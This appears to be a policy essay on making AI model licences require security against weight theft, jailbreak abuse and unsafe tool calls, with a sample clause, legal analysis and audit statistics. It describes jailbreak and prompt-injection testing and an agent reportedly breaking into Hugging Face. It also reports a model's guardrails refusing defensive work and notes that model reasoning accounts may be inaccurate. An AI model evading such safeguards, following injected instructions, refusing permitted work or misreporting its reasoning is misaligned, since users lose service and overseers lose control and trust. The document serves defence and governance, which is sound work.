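In January, the US testing centre CAISI (2026) asked the public how to secure agents, and named hijacking and backdoors among the risks. The five countries' guidance followed in May and contains most of the controls above. It also says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would stop a clinic from letting an assistant read its appointment list, even if the assistant could not change it. The advice to start with limited access and expand it gradually is more practical.

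The agencies recommend using an up-to-date list of threats for planning, such as those from OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues common software weaknesses. They caution that OWASP's 2025 list for language models may miss attacks specific to agents. Their further reading includes OWASP's top ten for agentic applications, which is probably a better starting point for a licensee that connects tools to the model.

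NIST's principles for agent identity, published on 27 October, distinguish what an agent may do from what it decides to try. Biometric Update quotes NIST's view that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and reports that NIST admits current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. A licensee can already use separate accounts and narrow permissions, but it may struggle to trace authority through a long chain of agents that delegate to one another.

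The advice that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. National Law Review explains that the agencies count an action caused by prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor as instructed, because an attacker directed it. The gym booking might therefore qualify as a control incident, but the theft of the building firm's contracts would not. This definition makes sense for studying how models behave on their own, but a licensee that recorded only control incidents would leave out many of the attacks it most needs to know about.

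## Writing the duty into a licence and enforcing it

A licensor that wants its licensees to adopt these protections has to describe them in words that a company can follow and a court can apply. It also needs a legal right to enforce them and a way to learn about breaches, which are harder to secure than clear wording.

### Four ways to word the duty

Suppose a licensor wants a company to protect its public chatbot against jailbreaks. It could set a general standard, such as "reasonable measures". It could list required controls, such as a guard model and a log of blocked requests. It could require a measured result, for instance that no more than 5% of test attacks succeed. Or it could require the company to follow a named outside standard, such as a NIST framework.

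| Wording | Clarity | Cost | Room to change | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General standard | Low until a dispute settles it | Cheap to write, expensive to argue about | High | Fairly easy, because a licensee can defend most weak measures |
| List of controls | High | Predictable, but some controls may be unnecessary | Low without an amendment | Easy to install a weak version of each control |
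| Measured result | High if the contract fixes the test | Repeated testing | High, because the licensee chooses the method | Possible by preparing for the test |
| Outside standard | Fairly high | Low for a company that already follows it | Depends on whoever updates the standard | Possible by covering only part of the business |

A general standard covers attacks nobody has thought of yet and becomes stricter as good practice improves. But licensees can't tell exactly what it requires, and the FTC's order against LabMD had the same problem. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) predicts that courts will scrutinise vague restrictions on AI models more than specific ones.

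A security manager can check a list of controls in an afternoon, but lists become outdated, and a licensee can satisfy one with controls that barely work.

Requiring a measured result avoids that problem, as long as the licence limits wrongly refused requests as well as successful attacks. This works for jailbreaks and tool calls, because a tester can attack the system hundreds of times. A list of required controls is better for theft, because thefts are too rare to show which licensees are careless. If badly protected weights have a 3% chance of being stolen each year, 97 out of 100 careless licensees will finish the year with a clean record.

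Citing an outside standard saves drafting and lets a company reuse work it has already done. The licence has to name the machines the standard must cover, or the company could apply it to its head office and run the model somewhere else. The licence also has to say which edition applies. A fixed edition goes out of date, but a licensee that agrees to follow every future edition accepts duties nobody has written yet. Ohio's law strikes a sensible compromise by giving companies a year to catch up with a new edition.

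The licensor can combine all four approaches. A list sets the minimum, a general standard covers what the list leaves out, targets for measured results apply to large services, and an outside standard saves companies from proving the same thing twice.

Standard wording across licences would help. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that the use restrictions in custom model licences are often "difficult to interpret". McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, interviewed four people who had released AI projects under licences that restrict use. One said people struggle to tell one licence from another, and another said writing a licence would have taken resources the project didn't have. The paper recommends standard clauses that developers can adapt for fields such as medicine. A security clause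 could work the same way, with fixed wording and the numbers set out in a schedule.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration, and a lawyer would need to adapt it. The numbers are examples.

1. Definitions. "Weights" means the model parameters supplied under this licence and those of any Derivative Model. A "Derivative Model" is any model that results from changing the supplied parameters. "Secret Weights" are Weights that the public cannot lawfully download. A Derivative Model of a public model counts as Secret Weights only if it is a High-Risk Model or learned from other people's personal or confidential data. A "High-Risk Model" is one that, according to Schedule A or the Licensee's own tests, gives substantial help with serious cyberattacks or biological weapons. A "Service" lets people outside the Licensee's organisation send requests to the model.
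2. General duty. The Licensee must take reasonable measures against theft and extraction of Secret Weights, jailbreak abuse of a Service, and unsafe tool calls. Foreseeable losses to the Licensor and to strangers count in deciding what is reasonable. A Licensee that follows a standard listed in Schedule B meets this general duty on the matters that standard covers.
3. Theft and extraction. A Licensee with Secret Weights must encrypt stored copies, keep a list of them, require two named people to approve each new copy, and keep access logs for a year. If it offers a Service using Secret Weights, it must withhold word scores by default and limit each account's requests.
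4. Jailbreak abuse. A Licensee that offers a Service must screen requests and answers with a guard model, have a person review the evidence before it permanently closes an account, and fix a serious reported jailbreak within seven days.
5. Unsafe tool calls. A Licensee that connects tools must give the model only the access its task needs, run the model's code in a sandbox without passwords or keys, require a person's approval for irreversible or high-value actions, keep logs the model cannot change, and maintain a stop switch.
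6. Tiers. The table below sets out which Licensees owe these duties. Good-faith security research does not breach this clause if the researcher keeps altered models off any Service.
7. Incidents. The Licensee must notify the Licensor within 24 hours of finding good evidence that someone has copied Secret Weights without permission. It has 72 hours to report a serious jailbreak or a tool call that has caused substantial harm.
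8. Sublicensees. Anyone who receives the Weights from the Licensee must promise the Licensor in writing to follow this clause. The Licensee must stop supplying a sublicensee that removes a required safeguard and does not restore it within 96 hours. Customers who connect their own tools to a Service must accept paragraph 5.
9. Review. The parties will review this clause by 1 December 2027 and every year after that. The Licensor may update paragraphs 3 to 5 with 90 days' notice, and a Licensee that objects may end the licence without penalty.
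10. Breach and ending. The Licensee has 30 days to correct a breach that was not deliberate. After that it owes the weekly sum in Schedule C for each missing control, and the Licensor may end the licence. When the licence ends, the Licensee must close any Service, delete all Secret Weights and their backups within 30 days, and certify that it has done so. It has 90 days if faster deletion would endanger anyone.

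| Tier | Licensees | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Individuals who run a public model privately; Services with a public model, fewer than 1,000 monthly users and no tools, unless the model is High-Risk | None under paragraphs 2 to 5 |
| Standard | Everyone else | Paragraphs 2 to 5, where relevant |
| Enhanced: large Services | Services with more than 100,000 monthly users | The standard duties, plus the targets in Schedule B for attacks and wrongly refused requests |
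| Enhanced: dangerous secrets | Holders of a High-Risk Model's Secret Weights | The standard duties, plus SL3 controls copied into Schedule B |

Paragraph 2 specifies whose losses count, which the Sedona test leaves uncertain. Requiring notice of theft within 24 hours gives a developer time to meet its own deadlines, such as New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident.

The 96-hour limit comes from California's AI Transparency Act, which Henderson and Lemley describe. The Act requires certain AI providers to put hidden marks in the content their systems generate, and to require licensees by contract to preserve the systems' ability to do so. A provider that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The illustrative clause gives a sublicensee the same 96 hours to repair the safeguard, because an honest company may have disabled it by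 mistake.

The targets in Schedule B should come from trials of current systems. A limit of 1% on wrongly refused requests might put most hosts in breach immediately, given the error rates in Young's tests of open guards.

Annual review works only when the licensor knows its licensees. A developer can't renegotiate with everyone who has downloaded a public model, though it could attach new terms to the next version.

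### A hobbyist, a hospital and a hosting company

A hobbyist who runs a small public model on a laptop to write dialogue for a computer game has no duties under the clause, even if they have removed the model's refusals. This is still true when 300 players start talking to the game's characters online. If 5,000 people a month play, the hobbyist has to add a guard model and fix serious jailbreaks. The hobbyist may find this too much work and move the game to a commercial host that does the filtering, which would be a reasonable outcome.

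A hospital has fine-tuned a public model on patient records to draft discharge letters. The new weights count as secret under paragraph 1, so the hospital must encrypt them, control copying and keep logs. Paragraph 4 doesn't require it to have a guard model, since only its own staff use the system. The model can read the records of the patient whose letter it is drafting, and a doctor approves each letter before it goes out. Any outside firm that holds a copy of the weights to maintain the servers must also accept the clause. The hospital should be doing most of this anyway to protect its patients.

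The hosting company has three million monthly users and offers 50 public models and one secret model under a private licence. It owes the enhanced duties for a large service. Suppose it spends $600,000 a year on a team that runs the guards and reviews accounts. That is 20 cents per monthly user, while the same team would cost $600 per monthly user at a service with 1,000 of them. This difference in cost per user is the main reason to make the duty depend on size.

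The host's business customers build their own products on its service, and some connect tools to it. Yuskeselieva (2026) argues in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* that cloud intermediaries preserve licence obligations in theory but make them invisible in practice. The host should therefore show customers the relevant terms before they first use a model. A bigger weakness is that the clause binds the host only for models whose licences contain it. If 45 of the 50 public models have permissive licences, a user blocked by one model's filter can pick another from the same menu.

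### Whether anyone owns the weights

Copyright would give the licensor its strongest claim, because it binds people who never agreed to the licence. Open-source software licences rely on this. The owner allows copying on certain conditions, and someone who copies without meeting them infringes the copyright.

Weights may not qualify for copyright. US law requires a human author, and Henderson and Lemley point out that an automated process sets the individual numbers. The developer chooses the data and training method, much as a customer instructs an artist without becoming the author. Copyright also excludes processes and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

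The best counterargument is that copyright protects compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that people can't easily read. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates code a programmer wrote, while nobody has written anything comparable for the weights. They think copyright protection for weights is unlikely, and cite scholars with similar doubts about Canadian and EU law. Michael Dolan, who leads legal programmes at the Linux Foundation, told TechTarget that a weights file is "basically data". Patents don't fit well either, since weights are not discrete inventions, as the essay *Shadow Derivatives* points out.

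This doubt about copyright matters much more for restrictive licences than for permissive ones. OpenMDW grants users copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights in whatever the publisher releases. If the publisher has no copyright, the user loses nothing. But a licensor can impose a security duty through copyright only if it holds a copyright that it could refuse to license.

Even a valid copyright might not help the licensor enforce every duty. American courts treat only some licence terms as conditions on copying, and the rest as ordinary promises. A promise to limit an assistant's access to email has little to do with copying, so the licensor would probably have to enforce it under contract law.

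### When a contract holds

The safest basis for the duty is a signed contract, followed by a gated download that requires each applicant to accept the terms. With a public download, the developer may struggle to prove that a particular user accepted the terms, especially if the user got the files from someone else.

Federal copyright law can also override, or "preempt", a contract that works like a private copyright. American courts disagree about when this happens. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court enforced a ban on commercial use of a database that came with boxed software. In 2022 another appeals court held that copyright law overrode a contract claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius, which did not own the lyrics, had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms.

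A federal judge in California took a similar view in 2024, when the social network X tried to use its terms to stop Bright Data from collecting public posts. But the judge distinguished terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users from a contract negotiated by two sophisticated parties. That distinction favours a developer that licenses secret weights to a bank.

Henderson and Lemley consider bans on training competing models the most likely to fail, because they closely resemble the terms in the Genius case. Rules against harmful use have a better chance, since they aim to prevent harm rather than control copying. By the same reasoning, duties to run a filter or restrict tools should be among the safer terms, and a flat ban on distillation among the riskiest. Developers would benefit from putting these terms in separate paragraphs, so that a court could strike out one and keep the others.

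### Who can sue, and for what

The licensor can sue the licensee and any sublicensee that has made it a direct promise, which is why paragraph 8 requires that promise. But people regularly repost models and derivatives under different licences, and someone who downloads such a copy has made no promise to the original developer.

Victims usually can't sue under the contract either. If criminals use a careless host's chatbot to defraud pensioners, the pensioners would need some other legal claim against the host. The licence could give them a right to sue, but few companies would accept open-ended liability to strangers.

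The licensor may also struggle to prove a loss, because it was the pensioners who lost their savings, while the developer has perhaps suffered some bad publicity. The illustrative clause therefore sets a weekly payment for each missing control. A court may refuse to enforce a payment that looks like a punishment, so the sum should be a fair estimate of the licensor's own losses, such as the cost of investigating and retesting the system.

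The expected payment also has to exceed the cost of complying. At $5,000 a week, a licensee would owe $260,000 for a year without a guard. If the licensor has only a one in four chance of finding out, the expected cost is $65,000, so a licensee that cared only about money would skip a guard costing $100,000 a year. Since the licensor can't simply raise the payment, it has to check more often.

A court order might be more useful than money, because a judge can order a host to switch on a guard or stop supplying a sublicensee. The list of controls makes such an order easier to write precisely.

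Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms, despite clear misuse. For example, people had used open image models to make sexual images of others without consent, which the licences generally prohibited. The San Francisco City Attorney sued some of the websites involved, but the models' developers did not. Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting its Llama model, then gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests.

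AI companies have their own reasons to avoid enforcing their licences in court. Many trained their models on material from websites whose terms may have forbidden that use. A developer that persuades a court to enforce its licence strictly may help those websites to sue it.

Disputes over negotiated licences are more likely to reach court. Fastcase, a legal research company, ended a data licence with the AI company Alexi and sued for breach of contract and misuse of trade secrets. Proskauer reports that Alexi asked the court in December 2025 to restore the position before the lawsuit. A licensee that depends on a model could do the same, so a licensor can't assume that termination will take effect immediately.

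Ending the licence doesn't recover the weights, because a dishonest licensee can sign the deletion certificate and keep a copy. *Beyond the Binary* cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. With sealed hardware, the licensor can at least refuse to renew the decryption key.

Licence terms can still influence companies that nobody sues. McDuff and colleagues (2024) point out that corporations have legal teams to make sure they comply with the agreements they sign. Henderson and Lemley accept that terms may have this effect, but warn that such terms can also deter honest researchers without stopping criminals. Meta's Llama 3.2 terms, for instance, forbid people to circumvent safety measures and make no exception for good-faith research. Paragraph 6 of the illustrative clause therefore includes an exception for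 such research.

Rewards may work better than threats. The law firm Reed Smith notes that many providers of closed models promise to cover customers against copyright claims over their output, usually on condition that the customer keeps the provider's filters on. A licensor could offer similar cover, or a lower price, to licensees that pass a security test. Licensees would then have a reason to submit evidence of compliance, and the licensor would not have to hunt for breaches.

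### Finding out who complies

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,704,180 models on Hugging Face. More than a million had no licence. Of the nearly 650,000 that did, 12.1% (about 78,000) had licences that restrict how people may use the model, and 61.5% had standard open-source licences.

The researchers also ran a website where developers could build such a licence from 25 clauses, ten of them mandatory. People created 308 licences there in 14 months. The clauses forbid uses such as deception, weaponry and malware, but none requires a licensee to guard files or filter abuse. The clause closest to a rule on tool calls is mandatory and bans fully automated decisions that create, change or end a binding obligation. It seems to bar an assistant from signing a purchase contract on its own.

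Licences are fairly easy to count because Hugging Face lists them in a machine-readable form, but McDuff and colleagues describe the tools for tracking compliance as "severely lacking". Code-scanning software can find a licensed model inside a product, but it may not reveal how the product uses the model. McDuff and colleagues suggest fingerprinting models, watermarking their outputs, and creating public forums where people can report violations. Large companies may have the resources to monitor use themselves, but universities and small developers often don't.

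Some security duties are easier to check than a ban on deception. For example, anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a public chatbot. But an outsider can't see whether the host has encrypted its backups, so a licensor that cares about theft needs the right to inspect.

### The dispute over open releases

Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 started an argument in the United States about whether to restrict open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had considered measures including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation. On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". More than 270 companies and organisations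 had signed it by 3 August.

The signatories concede that a developer can't control weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that open ones let many more people find weaknesses and build safeguards. They also don't want control of AI to concentrate in a few companies.

Google and OpenAI signed the letter soon after it appeared, leaving Anthropic the only leading American developer that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with much of the letter, but not with its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers.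 He called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and welcomed proposals to exempt less capable ones.

Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones, while NVIDIA sells chips to companies that want to run models themselves. Neither side was discussing a security duty for licensees, and supporting open weights doesn't rule one out. Black Forest Labs, for example, signed the letter, but its own licences require users to filter or review images.

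A more basic objection, from supporters of open source, is that a licence with a security duty isn't open source, because their definition requires that people be free to run, study, share and change software for any purpose. They are right, and a developer that adds such a duty should call its licence something else. Alternatively, it could keep the public licence permissive and put duties only in contracts for gated or secret weights. Henderson and Lemley would go further and leave restrictions on harmful use to legislatures, because lawmakers answer to the public, while AI companies write their terms alone.

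Small users may find even a short list of controls expensive. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that open weights give many poorer countries one of their few ways to build their own AI capacity. He cites research that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the processors AI needs. A duty that pushed every small company towards a large certified host would make poorer countries more dependent on foreign providers. The exemption for small services helps, but a regional host with 150,000 users would still owe the enhanced duties. Governments or large developers could pay for shared guards and tests that such hosts can use for free.

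A recent incident illustrates the objection about defenders. When the OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company first tried to analyse the attack with Claude Fable 5. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reports that the model's guardrails could not identify the company's work as defensive. Hugging Face switched to the open-weight GLM 5.2 and contained the attack very quickly.

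A duty that required filters everywhere could have blocked that defence too. The illustrative clause would not have blocked it if Hugging Face had run the model on its own machines for its own staff. A security team that relies on a commercial host would need to arrange a looser filter before an attack starts. The case for strict filters may be stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while developing and distributing defences would take years.

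The hardest objection to answer is that users can choose a rival model without the duty. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people into unmonitored use, and cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Discussing a ban on American businesses using open-weight models, Amodei similarly argued that the dangerous users are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. They are also unlikely to be licensees that read their contracts and comply.

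But a legitimate host can have dangerous customers, so asking the host to filter is still worthwhile. A law could require this of every host above a certain size, regardless of which models it offers or what their licences say. Users could then no longer avoid the filter by switching to another model on the same host. They could still go to a foreign host or run a model privately, though both take more effort. For secret weights the objection is much weaker, because a licensee that wants that particular model has to accept the developer's terms.

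## Testing whether a licensee meets the duty

A licensor can't tell from a signed licence whether the licensee has encrypted the weights or whether its guard model works. The licensor needs evidence, and the best kind depends on the danger.

### What each kind of evidence proves

The table lists the evidence roughly from weakest to strongest. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a company's systems, and adversarial testing means attacking the model's safeguards.

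| Evidence | Theft and extraction | Jailbreak abuse | Unsafe tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A named person claims to comply | As for theft | As for theft |
| Documents | The company has decided who may copy the weights | It has a procedure for reported jailbreaks | It has decided which actions need approval |
| Incident history | Little if clean, because thefts are rare and can go unnoticed | How fast it fixes known jailbreaks | Which mistakes it caught and how |
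| Configuration records | Encryption, access lists and limits in force that day | A guard is running, but not how well it works | Which tools and accounts the model can reach |
| Hardware attestation | Approved software is handling the weights | A built-in filter is running | Little, since the licensee sets permissions outside the sealed machine |
| Penetration test | Whether skilled people can reach the files | Little | Whether an intruder can take over the assistant's accounts |
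| Adversarial testing | Whether an account can harvest answers unnoticed | How often attacks succeed | How often a hostile message causes a harmful action |

A self-declaration takes little effort, and if it is false, the licensor can point to a clear breach. That may be enough for a small service. Documents add little unless someone checks them against what happened. For example, if the policy requires two people to approve each copy of the weights, the auditor can pick ten entries from the copy log and ask for the names of both approvers.

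The auditor should read configuration records on the live system, because a company can alter a screenshot. For a fixed rule, such as code that blocks every recipient outside the company, reading these records may prove more than hundreds of test attacks would, because it shows how the system will treat any address an attacker might choose.

Assessing the safety of tool calls usually requires several kinds of evidence. *Response to Consultation*, which the certification company AIUC sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The reviewer would examine the agent's permitted tools, transaction limits and past calls, and an independent tester would then try to make the agent exceed its permissions or limits. AIUC also warns against treating a model's account of its own reasoning as evidence, because the account may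 not match the steps the model took.

A test result applies only to the system the tester attacked. A dishonest licensee could switch its guard on for the test and off afterwards, so the licensor should run some tests without notice, through ordinary customer accounts.

### How many attacks a test needs

Suppose each attack has the same chance of success, p, and the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean result can't show that p is zero, because a weak safeguard may just have been lucky. Testers usually look for the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

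(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If all n attack attempts fail, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate, p, is roughly 3/n for small values of p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be about 3%. Supporting a claim that it is below 1% takes 299 attempts if none succeeds, and more if any does.

| Claim about the success rate | Attempts needed if none succeed | If one succeeds | If two succeed | Chance that 100 tries at this rate include a success |
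|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 99.4% |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 63% |
| Below 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 | 9.5% |

A service that passes the 299-attempt test may still be easy to abuse, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Closing each account after ten failed attacks cuts that chance to just under 10% per account. The tester should therefore measure the whole service, including how soon it closes accounts.

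Most services will let some attacks through, so a realistic licence sets a limit above zero. If the limit is 5% and the test uses 400 attacks, at most 12 can succeed for the result to support a rate below the limit. A host whose true rate is 3% would fail this test about four times in ten by chance. To pass more reliably, it needs a better guard or a larger test.

A weak host can also pass by luck. One with a true rate of exactly 5% has about a 4% chance of passing a single test, but if it runs the test 20 times in private, it has a better than even chance of getting at least one pass to show the licensor. The licence should therefore fix the number of attacks in advance and count every run.

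### Attackers who change their methods

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but in test sets they often aren't. Suppose a tester applies ten jailbreak templates to each of 30 forbidden topics, for a total of 300 prompts. If success depends almost entirely on the template, the tester has effectively made only ten attempts. If all ten fail, the tester can conclude only that the success rate is below about 26%.

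A more serious problem is that real attackers learn from refusals, change their approach and share whatever works. The success rate may stay near zero for weeks and then jump to nearly 100% once someone finds a good method. Testing with a fixed set of attacks can't predict this jump, and a licensee can tune its guard to attacks it has seen before. In the agent tests described earlier, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of adaptive ones.

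The test report should therefore include effort, time and severity as well as a rate. Effort means the hours, attempts and expertise the testers needed. Time means how long the service took to detect the attack and how long the fix took. Severity depends on what the attacker got, since a working method for stealing bank passwords matters more than an offensive poem.

Evaluators can treat hours of expert work much like attempts. Anthropic's testers spent about 1,736 hours on one version of its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. By the same rule of three, that result supports a rate of no more than about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours of similar effort. A thousand hobbyists working at once would put in 580 hours in about 35 minutes, although most of them would be less skilled than the testers.

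### How developers state their own targets

A licensor's own safety policy probably has no measurable targets to copy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

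Only two of the 12 developers scored above zero for setting measurable targets for containment, meaning protecting their models from theft. One was Google DeepMind, which scored 50% because it tied RAND's security levels to particular model abilities. No developer scored above 10% for measurable targets on safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues give "jailbreak success rate must be <1%" as an example of what was missing.

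Many policies do better at describing protections in words. G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for its written containment targets, which include making theft by a malicious group "highly unlikely". That aim is clear, but an auditor couldn't test it. Amazon scored 74% for its containment measures, partly because it named the encryption standards it uses, which an auditor can check quickly.

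Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive process for external verification of their containment measures, and each scored just 25%.

The grades cover developers' written policies, which may differ from what they do, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Some developers have revised their policies since. Still, a licensor that demands a measured jailbreak rate from its licensees may never have committed to one itself. Even a 1% target would mean little unless the licence also described the attackers and how long they could try.

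### What current standards check

Outside standards could save the licensor from designing its own assessment, but they check very different things.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will select controls from the agency's general security catalogue for five kinds of AI use, including language models and agents. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The project covers model weights, but NIST has so far posted only a concept paper and one outline. The outline, NIST (2026), covers only predictive AI, the kind that forecasts or classifies, so a licence for a language model can't usefully cite the overlays yet.

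The European standards body ETSI's finished standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), applies to companies that deploy or adapt a model as well as to those that create one. They must test the system before deployment, rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use, grant the system only the permissions it needs, and log its actions. The standard recommends independent security testers but does not require them. It also requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks but sets no pass mark, so two auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same safeguard. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described the companion document on assessing conformity as still in development.

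A separate ETSI specification from June, TS 104 033, sets a baseline for the computing platforms that run models, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026). It may suit a hosting company better.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains that an accredited body first reviews the documents and design of the management system, then checks how it operates in practice. A company with an excellent process for approving guard models can still approve a poor one.

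The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes a list of controls called the AI Controls Matrix. The group's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* tells auditors to check that independent audits happen at least every 12 months and to look for records of test attacks by outside specialists. This is more useful than reading policies, but the auditor is still judging a test that someone else ran.

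AIUC-1 comes closest to testing the behaviour a licensor cares about, though only for agents. According to Schellman (2026), the first firm authorised to audit against it, certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios, with new tests every quarter. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* lists as mandatory that outside experts test at least every three months whether an agent will take unauthorised actions or access restricted information.

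The UK government's AI Security Institute published guidance in 2025 on evaluating safeguards against misuse. Under this guidance, a developer states what its safeguards must prevent, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are good enough, plans post-release checks, and justifies its conclusion. This is a good outline for a jailbreak assessment, but the licence would have to set the numerical thresholds.

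| Standard | Main thing checked | Who certifies | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST overlays | Security controls for AI systems | Nobody | In development |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security from design to disposal | No dedicated scheme yet | Adopted December 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management of AI | Accredited certification bodies | In use; three-year certificates with yearly checks |
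| AI Controls Matrix | Controls and the records behind them | Independent auditors assess it | Version 1.1 in use |
| AIUC-1 | An agent's controls and behaviour | AIUC, after an outside audit | In use; few accredited auditors |
| UK safeguard guidance | Whether evidence supports the safeguards | Nobody | Available as guidance |

In Schedule B of the illustrative clause, a licensor could reasonably list AIUC-1 for tool calls. The licensor shouldn't accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that a chatbot resists jailbreaks or that nobody can copy the weights.

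### Assessing a mid-sized host

Suppose a hosting company has 150,000 monthly users and an email assistant built on a model that is secret under the illustrative clause but not high-risk. Schedule B allows no more than 5% of attacks to succeed and no more than 2% of harmless requests to be refused, and the 95% upper confidence limit for each rate must fall below its target.

The auditor begins with the weights. The host's list shows four encrypted copies, but a network search finds a fifth, unencrypted copy on an old test server. An engineer made that copy eight months ago without a colleague's approval. Penetration testers reach the server in two days using an employee's password. The traffic logs show no large transfers out, so there is no sign that anyone stole the file.

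Next, testers send the chatbot 400 varied attacks, and eight succeed. They also send 1,000 harmless requests typical of its customers, and the guard blocks 31. The host raises the guard's blocking threshold, which lets through more attacks as well as more harmless requests. In a retest with new prompts, the guard blocks 12 of 1,000 harmless requests, and 11 of 400 attacks succeed. Both results now pass, but by small margins.

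Two experts then spend 40 hours each trying to get past the guard. After 31 hours, one finds a method that produces working malware on six of ten forbidden tasks. The host blocks the method and its close variants within five days. The guard had flagged the expert's account 60 times, but nobody reviewed the account for three days.

For the email assistant, the testers plant instructions in 300 messages. The model proposes 14 forbidden actions, and the program around it blocks all of them. The auditor reads the blocking rule and confirms that it applies to every recipient, then tries the stop switch, which works.

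| Duty | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt, list and approve copies | One unlisted, unencrypted copy | Breach |
| Limit extraction | Word scores withheld; account limits work | Met |
| Resist jailbreaks | 8 of 400 attacks succeed at first, 11 after the change | Met |
| Avoid wrong refusals | 31 of 1,000 refused at first, 12 after the change | Breach, since corrected |
| Fix serious jailbreaks within seven days | Fixed in five days | Met |
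| Restrict tool calls | 14 bad proposals, no harmful action | Met |

The host deletes the fifth copy, closes the test server and shows the auditor a new search of its network. Because it does this within the 30 days the clause allows, it keeps its licence and owes no weekly payment. The clause sets no deadline for reviewing flagged accounts, so the three-day delay leads only to a recommendation. The licensor might want to add a deadline at the next annual review.

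### Breaches and successful attacks

The host breached its duty over the fifth copy, even though nobody stole that copy. An expert did get past the jailbreak guard, but the host had still met its duty on jailbreaks. A licence that treated every successful attack as a breach would punish careful companies when skilled attackers succeeded, and would encourage them to hide incidents.

Even a guard that catches 95% of ten abusive requests a day, as in the earlier example, lets through roughly 180 a year. When one of these leads to a crime, hindsight will usually make the attack look easier to prevent than it was, so the licensor should ask which controls were running at the time, what the host already knew about the weakness, and whether it responded by the deadline.

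A breach may also be unrelated to the damage. If a customer jailbreaks the chatbot while the forgotten copy is on the test server, the host has breached its duty by keeping the copy, but that didn't cause the jailbreak. The licensor could still require the host to delete the copy, but should not be able to use that breach to claim the losses from the jailbreak.

Testing whether a licensee meets the duty depends on records. A careless licensee could benefit from having none, because nobody could show what went wrong. The licence could therefore include a presumption of breach when the licensee can't produce the logs it agreed to keep.

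### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that hires its own auditor will tend to prefer a lenient one. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that the certified company picks both the auditor and the agent to be certified. A host could submit a harmless scheduling assistant, then display the certificate beside an agent that makes payments.

AIUC's independence is a further concern. It wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies they rated. The Cloud Security Alliance also describes AIUC's team finding gaps in a client's controls and then helping the client fix them, which makes it harder for AIUC to judge the result independently.

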